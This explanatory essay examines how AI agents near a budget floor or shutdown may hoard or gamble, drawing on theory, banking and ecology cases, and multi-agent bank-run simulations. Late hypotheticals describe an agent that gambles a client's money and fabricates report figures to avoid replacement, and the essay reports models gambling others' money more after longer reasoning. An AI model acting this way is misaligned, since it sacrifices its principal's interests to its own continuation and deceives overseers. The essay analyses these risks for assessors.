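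A longer horizon raises the value of continuing, but the gap between the best and worst continuation values may not grow as fast. A slightly better chance of survival can then outweigh a larger immediate reward.

A related theorem covers survival to the end of the horizon. Going bankrupt costs the agent exactly its current budget, so it chooses the action with the better long-term chance of survival if the increase in that chance, multiplied by the budget, is at least as large as the expected gains it gives up in cases where it survives. In the three-round game, choosing silver first raises the chance of survival from 37.5% to 50%. With a budget of 1, the agent has little to lose, so this increase is worth only 0.125, less than the 0.5 in gains it would give up.

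The theorem on risk seeking ranks actions by their optimistic reward, which is the sum of their possible gains weighted by probability, ignoring losses. At a low enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest optimistic reward if its lead over every other action is large enough to outweigh the budget and the possible loss of continuation value. The last round has no continuation value, so the lead only has to be at least as large as the budget. Gold has an optimistic reward of 5 and silver has 1, so the theorem guarantees that the agent picks gold up to a budget of 4, although the actual switching point is 8. With three rounds left and a budget of 1, the theorem requires a lead of 5. Gold leads by only 4 but is still the better choice.

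The theorems explain the direction in which the budget and the horizon shift the agent's behaviour, but an assessor who needs the switching point should solve the game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues solved a larger example with ten randomly generated actions and found the same pattern. At low budgets, the agent exploited limited liability when the horizon was short and gave up reward for safety when it was long.

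An agent that counts only this week's profit faces a last round every week, however long the business lasts.

### When the best action jumps and when it bends

In the last round of the coin game, the agent switches from gold to silver as its budget rises past 8, but its expected final budget changes continuously. The expected final budget is b/2 + 5 just below 8 and b + 1 just above it, and both formulas give 9 at 8. More generally, if an agent chooses from a finite list of actions and the value of each action varies continuously with the budget, the highest of those values does too. The best action changes only when another action's value overtakes it.

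*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a similar result for changes in the reward instead of the budget. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step, changing every reward by at most some amount changes the value of the best policy by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.95, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can change the value by no more than 0.2. But if two actions are exactly tied, even the smallest change in the rewards can switch the choice from one to the other. Small changes in the environment can also change the best action. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent has to run against a treadmill to reach a reward. If the agent is only slightly faster than the treadmill, a small increase in the treadmill's speed makes the reward unreachable, and the best policy changes completely.

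The floor can also make the value itself jump. Suppose the coin game allows fractions and two rounds are left. With a budget of exactly 10, a failed flip of gold ends the game, so the agent chooses silver, which is worth 12. With a budget of 10.01, a failed flip leaves the agent with 0.01, so it can still play the last round, where gold is worth about 5. This makes gold the better choice and raises the value to about 13.

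An assessor should therefore look closely at balances near the size of a single large loss. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, finds that the best action changes at this point in a model where both actions are profitable on average. The safe action gains 1, while the risky one has a 65% chance of gaining 24 and otherwise loses 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy takes the safe action in the 30 or so states nearest the floor, where one loss would be fatal, and the risky action above them. In a smaller version of the model, random noise of up to half the size of the loss did not move the boundary.

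In other problems, the best action changes gradually. Suppose an agent can stake any amount on an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time, and it maximises the average logarithm of its wealth above the floor. Its best stake is 20% of its wealth above the floor. With a floor of 90, it stakes 2 at a wealth of 100 and 1 at a wealth of 95, and the stake shrinks smoothly to zero at the floor. The objective is strictly concave in the stake, meaning that each extra unit staked adds less than the one before, so each level of wealth has only one best stake. As long as the payoffs and the range of permitted stakes also vary continuously, the best stake cannot jump.

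Giving an agent a continuous range of choices doesn't guarantee that its best action changes gradually if the payoff isn't strictly concave. Suppose that in the last round of the coin game the agent could divide its play between the coins in any proportion. A little gold lowers its average payoff, because gold is worth less than silver while the agent bears the full loss. Once it has enough gold for a failed flip to bankrupt it, more gold raises its average, since it keeps the larger gains and loses nothing further. The best choice is therefore always all gold or all silver, and the agent still goes from one to the other at a budget of 8. Limited liability makes the payoff convex, so giving an agent finer control over its stakes may not remove the jump.

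When an agent has many actions to choose from, its best policy can change in a series of small jumps. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) analyses a firm that chooses among several activities with different risks and costs while its position moves between failure and a target. The best policy has a series of thresholds at which the firm switches activity. Depending on the case, it uses the safest activities near failure and the riskiest near the target, or the reverse, with moderate ones in the middle. The switch at each threshold is abrupt, but the change is small when neighbouring activities are similar.

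Randomness in the agent's choices also smooths jumps. Xu proves that the policy changes continuously with the reward if the agent is also rewarded for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. This reward makes the agent choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. In the last round of the coin game, with a weight of 0.25 on entropy, the probability of gold falls from 95% at a budget of about 6.5 to 5% at about 9.5. With a weight of 0.025, the same fall happens between about 7.85 and 8.15. A tester trying every whole-number budget would see a gradual decline at the larger weight and a jump at the smaller one, although both changes are continuous.

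### Whether trained agents follow the calculation

The analysis so far describes an agent that solves its problem perfectly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models to see whether real systems behave similarly. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3), and two were not (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model had a $1 budget and had to choose its first coin.

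With three rounds to play and permission to compute as long as they needed, all three reasoning models chose gold. When told to answer quickly and intuitively, they chose silver. The two models without extended reasoning also chose silver. With ten rounds, all five models chose silver. These choices match the calculation wherever a model had time to make it. The paper presents the test as qualitative and does not claim statistical significance. Newer models have since replaced all five.

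The models' explanations make the match less impressive. With three rounds, o3 gave the correct values of about 6.88 and 6.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did a correct backward induction. Claude reported a careful calculation without showing one. It said a win would let it play the remaining rounds safely, but a win followed by safe play is worth exactly as much as starting with silver. With ten rounds, Gemini counted a failed first flip as a loss of the full $10. That comparison would have favoured silver with three rounds as well, by 3 to 1. So its change from gold to silver came at least partly from reading the rules differently, and doesn't show that it had worked out the effect of the horizon.

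The prompt allowed both readings. It said that the player would "need to pay up" after a losing flip and that play would stop when the money ran out, but it didn't say who would owe any part of the loss left unpaid. If the player owes it, silver is the right answer at every horizon.

The models may choose silver in their quick answers because limited reasoning makes them averse to risk, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest, or because they simply compare the coins' averages, 1 and 0. Either way, more reasoning made these models more willing to gamble with someone else's money. An assessor who tests an agent with a small reasoning allowance may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold when the agent has more time.

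A real agent may misjudge its budget or not know its odds. *BAGEN* (2026) asked five frontier models to estimate their budgets in the middle of a task, and found that they were too optimistic and recognised failure late. An agent that overestimates its budget may change its behaviour at a lower balance than the calculation predicts, or never change it. *The Survival Bandit Problem* proves that when an agent has to learn the odds as it acts, no policy can come close to the best possible result in every case, because exploring a bad option may bankrupt the agent before it has learned the odds. This difficulty disappears if the budget is larger than the total the agent could lose over the whole horizon.

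How well an agent learns by trial and error where the best action changes depends heavily on how often training brings it near the floor. In Chen's study, a simple learning program with no knowledge of the odds reproduced the calculated pattern of safe and risky play. It kept a separate estimate for every balance and action. But each of its 500,000 training episodes began at a balance picked uniformly at random, and half of its choices were random exploration, so it had plenty of practice near bankruptcy.

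Ordinary training may provide far less. Suppose an agent learns the coin game with a starting budget of 50 and ten rounds. It normally plays silver but tries gold at random in 5% of rounds. Gambling is the better choice if the agent enters the last round with a budget below 8. This happens in about one episode in a million, almost always because the agent has lost five gold flips and played silver in the other four rounds. Over 500,000 episodes, the agent would face this situation an average of about 0.5 times.

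The agent then learns almost nothing from the reward about what to do there. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from previously collected data, makes the general point that training never evaluates the policy or its value estimates in situations missing from the data, so the agent can take unexpected and mistaken actions when it meets them. A program with a separate estimate for each balance would keep whatever estimate it started with. A neural network would extend what it had learned at higher balances, so it might keep playing silver where the calculated best action is gold. It could also do something that couldn't be predicted from either the calculation or its ordinary behaviour.

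Rare events can slow learning even when they occur. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied agents looking for a partner to cooperate with when few were interested. Methods that improve a policy by following the gradient of its reward, as most language model training does, did worse at finding a good policy as these opportunities became rarer. A method that tried many policies and kept the most successful was unaffected. It might not have the same advantage with bankruptcy, because trying whole policies doesn't help if hardly any trial comes near the floor.

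Training can also make a useful response rarer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how ordinary training on average reward can make rare but excellent attempts less likely, until the model hardly ever produces them and can no longer learn from them. The same could happen to a good way of recovering from a low balance if it is seldom useful in the situations that make up most of training.

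Even with frequent practice, an agent may not learn the calculated policy. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) analyses a gambler who makes double-or-nothing bets at unfavourable odds until reaching a target or going broke. The value of the gambler's position varies so irregularly with the balance that a neural network cannot represent it exactly. Without discounting, a standard learning method can also settle on completely wrong values that satisfy the same equation as the correct values. Several policies can also be equally good. With 15/32 of the target, for example, the gambler does equally well to stake everything or just 1/32 of the target, so two perfectly trained agents could behave very differently at the same balance.

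## Predicting whether an agent will hoard or gamble

An assessor can solve the coin game because it has two actions with known odds. A real agent may have hundreds of possible actions with odds that nobody has measured, so the assessor may be able to predict only the direction in which the agent's behaviour will change near the floor.

Two well-known accounts give opposite predictions. Danielsson argues that banks in danger give up profit for safety. The economics of limited liability implies that these banks take more risk, because someone else pays for the worst losses. Researchers have tested these ideas on banks, indebted firms and hungry birds, and each prediction is right under some conditions.

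### Hoarding in August 2007

On 9 August 2007, at the start of the subprime crisis, the markets in which banks lend to each other froze. In *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Interbank Markets*, Acharya and Merrouche (2013) found that the large banks that settle payments in the UK increased their demand for liquidity, meaning money they could use at once, by 30% immediately afterwards. Demand was higher on days with heavy payments and for banks with greater credit risk, and it pushed up the overnight interest rate between banks.

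Danielsson uses the same month as an example of the survival motive, and says that banks in a crisis accept significant losses to move into the safest assets, such as central bank reserves. The UK evidence supports the direction he predicts, but it is weaker support for his claim that profit becomes irrelevant, since a 30% rise is well short of a complete change of business. The differences between banks also suggest that the response grew with each bank's exposure. Because the shock was sudden, the data cannot show how the same banks would have responded to a slower one.

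### Archegos and its brokers

Archegos was a private firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It bet on the shares of a few companies through swaps, contracts under which banks bought the shares and passed the gains and losses on to Archegos. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks demanded more collateral than Archegos could pay.

Hwang asked the banks to hold off selling. *In Archegos fire sale, Credit Suisse, Nomura burned by slow exit*, by Scuffham, Marshall and Neghaiwi, reports that Credit Suisse favoured waiting, but Goldman Sachs began selling before the market opened on Friday 26 March and sold more than $10.5 billion of shares. Morgan Stanley had already sold $5 billion of shares at a discount on Thursday evening, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley exited part of Archegos holdings before most rivals*. Danielsson puts the losses at about $5.5 billion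 for Credit Suisse and $2 billion for Nomura, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley mostly avoided losses.

Danielsson tells this story to show that speed matters in a crisis. But none of the four banks was close to bankruptcy that week, so the story shows how banks limit a large loss rather than how they behave when they are close to failing. It also shows that a safe action can disappear while an institution is deciding whether to take it, since each sale lowered the price the next bank could get.

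Archegos took more risk when it was close to failure. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), alleges in its complaint that the firm added about $2.6 billion of positions on 23 March, mostly in its largest holdings, to prop up prices and avoid further demands for collateral. By the next morning it had almost no cash left. Its capital fell from $36.2 billion to $9.2 billion in three days, and its banks lost billions. A jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, in July 2024, and a judge later sentenced him to 18 years for market manipulation and fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*).

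A bank could protect itself by selling at a discount, but Archegos could not, because its largest positions would have taken months to sell without moving the market.

The firm also lied in its last days. On 24 March an employee told one bank that Archegos had $9 billion in cash, and the bank released $248 million of collateral. But the SEC dates false statements about the size of the firm's positions to October 2020 or earlier, so the threat of failure did not cause the lying. An assessor who finds an agent lying near its floor should check whether it also lies when it is far from failure.

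### Gambling for resurrection

Economists have for decades described excessive risk-taking by troubled banks as "gambling for resurrection" (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*). Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and owes 100 to depositors, whom the government insures. If it keeps its assets safe, its owners get nothing and the insurer pays 2. It could instead make a loan that leaves it with assets of 118 one time in four and 78 otherwise. Its assets would then fall to 88 on average, but its owners would expect to gain 4.5, because they keep 18 if the loan succeeds and lose nothing if it fails. The insurer's expected bill would rise from 2 to 16.5.

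The standard example is the crisis among US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Benston explains that thrifts held long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and funded them with short-term deposits. When the rate on new thirty-year mortgages rose above 18% in 1979–81, the thrifts' old mortgages lost much of their value and many thrifts became insolvent.

*Troubled savings and loan institutions* describes how regulators left troubled thrifts open, lowered the capital requirement, refrained from enforcing it and let thrifts hold more loans other than mortgages. Of the 300 largest troubled thrifts, only 13% had recovered by the end of 1989. In the early 1980s these survivors operated much like the thrifts that later failed, but in the mid-1980s they minimised risk while the others took more.

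This timing matters for prediction because insolvency came first, and the two groups diverged only after the rules had given them more ways to take risks and more time to take them. The study grouped thrifts by how they ended up, so it cannot show that risk-taking caused the failures, and the weakest thrifts may have had the strongest reason to gamble. But if gambles had often paid off, many of the survivors would have been successful gamblers, and on the whole they were not.

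The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* shows that the estimated cost of thrift failures rose from about 3% of the failed thrifts' assets in 1983 to 48% in 1988. Delay and falling property values caused part of that increase, so not all of it can be attributed to gambling.

### Indebted firms and banks that became more cautious

Jensen and Meckling argued in 1976 that the same incentive exists in any firm with large debts. Shareholders receive the gains from a risky project, while lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Economists call it risk-shifting when a firm takes on riskier projects for this reason.

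In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) looked for risk-shifting in 184 American oil and gas firms. These firms can drill exploratory wells or development wells in proven fields, and they must report their spending on each. Exploratory wells failed 26.4% of the time, and development wells only 4.3%. A well takes one to a few months to drill, and a big discovery could rescue a firm in trouble, so risk-shifting should be easy to find in this industry.

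Gilje instead found that firms took less investment risk when they were in financial distress. In an average year, firms put 32% of their investment into the risky category. The share was about 7 percentage points lower in the quarter of observations with the most debt relative to the firm's market value. It was also lower in the year before a bankruptcy, though the sample contained only 16 bankruptcies.

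Firms that plan to take fewer risks may choose to borrow more, which could produce the same pattern. Gilje therefore used the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. Because firms owned different mixes of oil and gas, the collapses hit some harder than others with similar debts. In the working-paper version, Gilje (2015) reports that the estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the harder-hit group and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The harder-hit firms cut their risky share by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Gilje repeated the comparison around 2001 and 2005, when there had been no crash, and found no such difference.

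The reduction was concentrated in firms with more bank debt, debts due sooner, or stricter covenants, which are financial conditions attached to a loan. None of the covenants mentioned exploration, but a firm that must soon ask its bank for another loan has a reason to look safe. Jensen and Meckling themselves noted that a manager who expects to raise money again would be harmed by a bad reputation.

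Hoarding can include spending money to look safe. For example, Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, found that heavily indebted oil and gas firms completed projects early, especially before renegotiating their debts, which lowered the projects' long-run returns. The evidence suggested that they did this to increase the value of their collateral.

Banks show a similar pattern. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz studied US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020). They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth for both capital and the losses it could absorb relative to its normal swings in profit. Such a bank was 18 or 19 percentage points more likely to fail within three years, against a base rate of about 2%. In the year after being classed as distressed, banks typically cut their assets, staff and dividends.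 They also raised their ratio of capital to assets, by about 0.8 percentage points outside a crisis and by less during one.

Banks that went on to fail also shrank their assets and workforce, so counting only survivors does not fully explain the result. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that some banks may have gambled even though the average bank did not, and that distressed banks might have become even more cautious without a safety net. Other researchers have found risk-shifting in particular settings. Gilje cites a 2008 study by Eisdorfer in which distressed firms invested more when markets were more volatile, as the theory predicts.

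The studies of firms and banks use annual and quarterly data. They can show which way behaviour moved, but not whether it jumped at some level of debt.

### The energy-budget rule

A small bird in winter must eat enough by dusk to survive the night. Biologists have asked whether it should choose a steady source of food or a variable one with the same average. Stephens gave the standard answer in 1981, the energy-budget rule, which amounts to Roy's rule with food in place of wealth. If total intake is roughly normally distributed, the bird should choose the steady source when the average is enough to survive on and the variable source when it is not.

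Suppose a bird has ten feeder visits left before dusk. One feeder always gives 3 seeds, and the other gives 0 or 6 with equal chance. If the bird needs 28 more seeds to survive, ten visits to the steady feeder will give it 30, while ten visits to the variable feeder give it only a 62% chance of getting enough. If it needs 33, it will starve if it uses only the steady feeder, but has a 38% chance of survival if it uses the variable feeder for all ten visits.

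The bird can raise its chance of survival further, to 75%, by using the variable feeder only until it is one win ahead and then returning to the steady one. An agent that gambles well therefore stops as soon as it can survive without gambling, so an observer who saw only the later visits would think the bird was cautious.

Early experiments matched the rule. In 1980 Caraco, Martindale and Whittam offered captive yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a fixed number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to meet their needs preferred the fixed reward, and those getting too little preferred the variable one. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues produced the same reversal by changing the temperature. Juncos chose the fixed reward at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, but results at two temperatures don't show how steep the change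 is between them.

Later reviews found less support for the rule. In 1996, Kacelnik and Bateson found that animals tended to avoid variation in the amount of food but prefer variation in the delay before it arrived, a difference the rule does not predict. In 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden judged the evidence for the predicted switch to be weak. The rule's arithmetic is sound, so the more likely explanations are that many animals do not follow it or that the experiments rarely put them in the situation it describes.

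### A checklist for the direction

Four questions account for most of the differences between these cases.

1. Which available action gives the best chance of survival, and is it a safe one? The brokers could sell, but Archegos and the insolvent bank in the example had no safe way out.
2. How much time is left? More time can let an agent recover by safe means, and it also increases what the agent can still earn if it survives.
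3. Who pays for losses larger than the agent's budget, and can they intervene? Lenders to the oil firms could refuse the next loan. The thrifts' regulators held back for years.
4. What does the agent gain by surviving?

The fourth answer can favour either hoarding or gambling. An agent that gains a great deal by surviving will tend to choose the action that makes survival most likely. It will hoard while a safe action can secure its survival, and may gamble once none can. An agent that gains little by surviving will act mainly for the immediate payoff, and the answer to the third question then determines whether its worst losses count.

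A hypothetical agent translates documents and earns $20 a week after costs. It has $300 and 100 weeks left to run, it maximises its expected final balance, and its operator stops it if the balance reaches zero. It gets one offer of an advertising campaign that costs $300 upfront and has a 60% chance of immediately bringing in $700. The campaign gains $120 on average, but accepting it would leave the agent with $2,700 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, an average of $1,620. Declining leaves the agent with $2,300, so it hoards.

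With $301, the agent would accept, because a failed campaign would leave it with $1 and its steady income would continue. With $300 and fewer than 15 weeks left, it would also accept, because it would have less future income to lose. Nobody else bears an excess loss in any of these cases, so the principal mainly has to decide whether the agent should count income beyond the end of its term.

A second hypothetical agent buys and resells advertising space on a client's account. Its operator will replace it unless it has at least broken even by the end of the quarter. It is $40 down with one deal left. A safe deal earns $5. A risky deal has a 20% chance of earning $50 and otherwise loses $100, which the client pays.

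The safe deal guarantees replacement, so an agent that wants to continue and does not count the client's losses will choose the risky one. This costs the client $75 on average compared with the safe deal. If the agent were only $5 down, the safe deal would be enough to avoid replacement, and the agent would have no reason to gamble. It would also choose the safe deal if it had to count every dollar of the client's gains and losses, unless it valued staying in operation at more than $375.

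The first question has to cover actions that nobody intended to offer the agent. If this agent also writes the quarterly report, its best chance of survival may be to take the safe deal and invent the missing $35 in the report, much as the models playing financial managers did in Lu and colleagues' study.

### From banks and birds to software

The arithmetic applies to any agent that pursues a goal subject to a floor, but the frequencies of hoarding and gambling observed in firms do not apply to software agents. Managers of distressed firms have careers to protect and can go to prison, and their lenders watch them. A software agent faces none of this unless its operator builds an equivalent. Gilje's results therefore offer only limited reassurance about an agent that runs on a company's credit with no one checking its trades.

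The thrifts may be just as poor a guide in the other direction. Their owners kept the profits of a successful gamble, whereas a language model keeps no money. Whether a model acts as if it gains by continuing depends on its training and instructions, and one that doesn't act this way has no reason to gamble for survival. It may still imitate the desperate traders or prudent bankers in its training text, even when that isn't the best action.

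The junco research is a reason not to assume that an agent will take the action that is best for it. Survival matters more to a bird than to any program, yet later experiments did not reliably find the predicted switch. The checklist can help an assessor judge whether hoarding or gambling is the greater concern, but the agent may not behave as predicted. Software is easier to study than banks or birds in one respect, because a tester can return the same agent to the same balance hundreds of times and count how often it makes each choice.

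## Checking whether many agents will switch together

Repeated tests of one agent show how it behaves while other agents do nothing. Once deployed, it shares a market with other agents, and when it sells an asset or withdraws a deposit, it lowers a price or drains a reserve that they depend on. This moves them closer to bankruptcy or shutdown.

Suppose ten agents hold the same asset at a price of 100. Each sells everything if the price falls below 95, and each sale lowers the price by 1. If bad news takes the price to 94, an agent alone in the market would sell and bring it to 93, but with ten agents, all of them would sell and bring it to 84.

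Giving the agents different limits helps only if the limits are far enough apart. With limits at 95, 94, 93 and so on, each sale triggers the next and the price still ends at 84. With limits at 95, 93, 91 and so on, the first agent sells, the price stops at 93, and no other agent has to sell. Testing only the first agent would give the same result in all three markets.

These agents follow fixed rules, but an agent that thinks about what the others will do may leave before it reaches any limit because it expects them to leave.

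### The run-or-stay model

Danielsson and Uthemann analyse this second kind of exit. In their model, many investors, some human and some AI, each decide after a shock whether to stay or to run by selling or withdrawing. The resilience of the financial system, θ, is the share of investors whose exit it can survive. A crisis occurs if a larger share exits. Staying has a cost c, such as the cost of financing a position, and pays b if there is no crisis, where b is larger than c.

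| | No crisis | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | b − c | −c |
| Run | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor receives a private signal, which is θ plus an error specific to that investor, and everyone sees the same public signal, which is θ plus another error.

Without the public signal, each investor runs if its private signal falls below a cut-off. An investor whose signal is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between running and staying. It does not know whether its signal is high or low compared with everyone else's, so it treats every share of runners between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that this share is no larger than θ is then θ. Staying is therefore worth bθ − c on average and running is worth 0, so the two are equal when θ = c/b.

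If c/b is 0.4, a crisis occurs whenever resilience, θ, is below 0.4. Many of these crises are avoidable. When θ is 0.3, for example, every investor would earn b − c if all of them stayed, but they run because each expects too many others to run.

### How speed raises the threshold

Danielsson and Uthemann then let the two groups differ in speed. An AI agent that tries to run always succeeds, while a human succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets the payoff from staying. Let μ be the share of investors that are AI agents. If everyone tries to run, all the AI agents get out but only a fraction p of the humans do, so the largest possible run is (1 − μ)p + μ.

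The indifferent investor now treats every run from zero up to that maximum as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is θ divided by the maximum, and staying is worth nothing on average when that chance equals c/b. The threshold is therefore:

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ]

The table uses c/b = 0.4 and two values of p.

| Share of AI agents | Largest possible run, p = 0.5 | Threshold, p = 0.5 | Threshold, p = 0.9 |
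|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When humans withdraw only half the time, a system with a resilience of 0.35 is safe if none or half of the investors are AI agents, but not if all of them are. When humans withdraw 90% of the time, the share of AI agents makes little difference. That case may be closer to modern banking. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) point out in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* that depositors at Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023.

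The threshold rises in the formula because more of those who try to leave succeed. Danielsson and Uthemann attribute the increase to a race in which each investor wants to leave before the others, but their payoffs contain no such race, because a successful run is worth 0 however many others have already left. In a real market, late sellers get worse prices, which gives investors another reason to run that the formula leaves out.

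### Sharper signals and shared signals

More precise private information makes a run more complete without changing the threshold below which the system fails. Suppose all investors can get out, the threshold is a resilience of 0.4, and private signals are spread evenly within 0.1 of the true resilience. At a resilience of 0.45, 15% of investors run needlessly and the system survives. At 0.35, 65% run and it fails. If the signals are ten times as precise, nobody runs at 0.45 and everyone runs at 0.35. The range of resilience over which investors go from all running to none running narrows from 0.28–0.48 to about 0.39–0.41.

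AI can therefore be stabilising when a shock is small, since fewer investors leave a sound system by mistake. Danielsson and Uthemann expect it to reduce everyday volatility and make extreme events worse. But they also argue that AI is least reliable in a crisis, for which past data are a poor guide. If so, its private signals may be least precise in a crisis, when the model's prediction depends on precise signals, and the switch could be less complete than predicted.

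Shared information, by contrast, can leave two outcomes possible. Suppose everyone knows that the resilience is 0.6. Staying is best for an investor that expects all the others to stay, but running is best if it expects them all to run, because a run by everyone exceeds 0.6. Everyone staying and everyone running are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no investor could do better by acting differently on its own. Private signals can rule out one of them by making each investor unsure what the others have seen, but both remain possible when the public signal is precise enough relative to the private ones.

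An assessor then can't tell from the balance sheet which outcome will occur. A rumour that everyone reads could determine the outcome, and a promise of central-bank support could rule out the worse one.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI agents give more weight to public signals because they use similar data and model designs. The previous assumption has the opposite effect, since better private signals reduce the relative weight of public ones. The effect of AI on the number of equilibria therefore depends on whether it improves private or public information more.

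The model also assumes that all investors are rational, face the same simple payoffs and differ only in speed and private information. Experiments with AI agents can test how far these assumptions hold.

### An experiment with fund investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, put AI agents in charge of shares in a simulated mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are active and choose whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

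2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the others do, an investor does best to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when it is above about 0.76 (printed as 0.77 in the paper). In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. At 0.65, for example, staying pays 1.30 if nobody else redeems but only 0.85 if all 29 other active investors do.

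The width of this middle range depends on how costly the assets are to sell. If raising 1 required selling only 1.05 of assets, the range would end at about 0.54. If it required selling 1.35, the range would end at 0.97.

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of what each action has earned in each situation. Training had 25 rounds of 500,000 episodes, and each agent chose at random in about 100,000 episodes per round. The second was DeepSeek's R1, a language model that received a description of the payoffs and reasoned about what to do. Each of the 30 investors was a separate call to the same model with the same prompt.

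When only one investor was active, both kinds of agent switched from redeeming to staying at about 0.5, as they should. In a group of 30, the Q-learning agents all redeemed below about 0.558 and all stayed above it, round after round. At a value such as 0.53, the same type of agent would therefore stay if alone but redeem in the group. At the group's switching point, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if it expected each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

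The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund's assets earned their full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which left the average return unchanged. The Q-learning agents still redeemed together at values of θ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is best whatever the others do. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a few bad experiences make an agent avoid an action and so stop learning about it.

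This happens because each default cuts the agent's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. At a θ of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row bring that estimate down from 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming, so the agent redeems. Unless it randomly tries staying again, it won't find out that staying is better, and these random tries become rarer as training goes on.

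Limiting the loss from a default helped. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same, the switching point fell by about 20 percentage points. Slower learning delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

A test of a single agent could have caught this fault. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Anand and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent acting alone also redeemed too often when there was a risk of default. Thirty agents made the same mistake because they all learned in the same way from the same kind of bad luck.

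### Identical language models that disagreed

The language-model investors behaved quite differently. All of them redeemed below 0.5 and stayed above the upper limit, but in between they split. Their written reasoning showed that they stayed if they expected the others to stay. They redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, considered the worst case, or gave the others an even chance of either choice. The prompt gave no reason to prefer one of these approaches, and tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to switch the model from one to another. Adding the risk of default hardly changed the results.

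This is evidence against the idea that copies of one model must act alike. The theory also does not predict this outcome, since all the investors make the same choice in both equilibria with shared information.

Private information made the copies agree on how to decide. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their choices followed the theory closely. With readings accurate to within 0.01, nearly all switched within a narrow range around 0.57. Private signals therefore make the group easier to predict, but they also bring back the sudden joint switch. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents such signals as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour.

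The result may be particular to R1, a model from 2025. In the earlier draft, OpenAI's o3-mini, given no private signals, switched from redeeming to staying in an almost perfect step. Fewer R1 agents redeemed when the prompt kept the same payoffs but left out all mention of funds and investors. The experiment also did not mix models, and the language-model investors decided once, without seeing anyone else leave.

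### Runs that unfold over several rounds

Fu and colleagues simulated a bank run in which agents could see the damage done by earlier withdrawals. In each of twelve rounds, 15 agents acting as depositors decide whether to withdraw. The bank pays them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, and every depositor sees the bank's overall condition one round late. The bank would survive if the depositors stayed.

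It failed in 27 of 35 episodes, or 77%. In a similar game, eight lenders decided whether to renew a company's loans as they came due. The company defaulted in 29 of 35 episodes, and in 26 of those it did so before any of its own investments had paid out. In a third game, investors could fund a project and were refunded if it did not go ahead. Only 23% of those episodes failed. Hesitation does less damage there because an investor who waits doesn't use up anything the others need.

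The seven language models differed widely. When DeepSeek's model played every depositor, the bank survived all five episodes, but when it played every lender, the company defaulted in all five. With Claude Sonnet, the bank failed every time and the company survived three times out of five. A model's good record in one kind of run is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

These failure rates are not forecasts, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the conditions near the point where failure becomes likely. Even in a more favourable version, though, only 3 of 20 banks survived. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. Even a small chance of withdrawing adds up over twelve rounds, so this design can produce a run when agents have only mild doubts.

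Allowing depositors to form a coalition and commit to staying raised the bank's survival rate from 23% to 74%. Early promises mattered most across the commitment schemes tested. Episodes in which agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they had committed at most 10%.

### When traders share a model or a news feed

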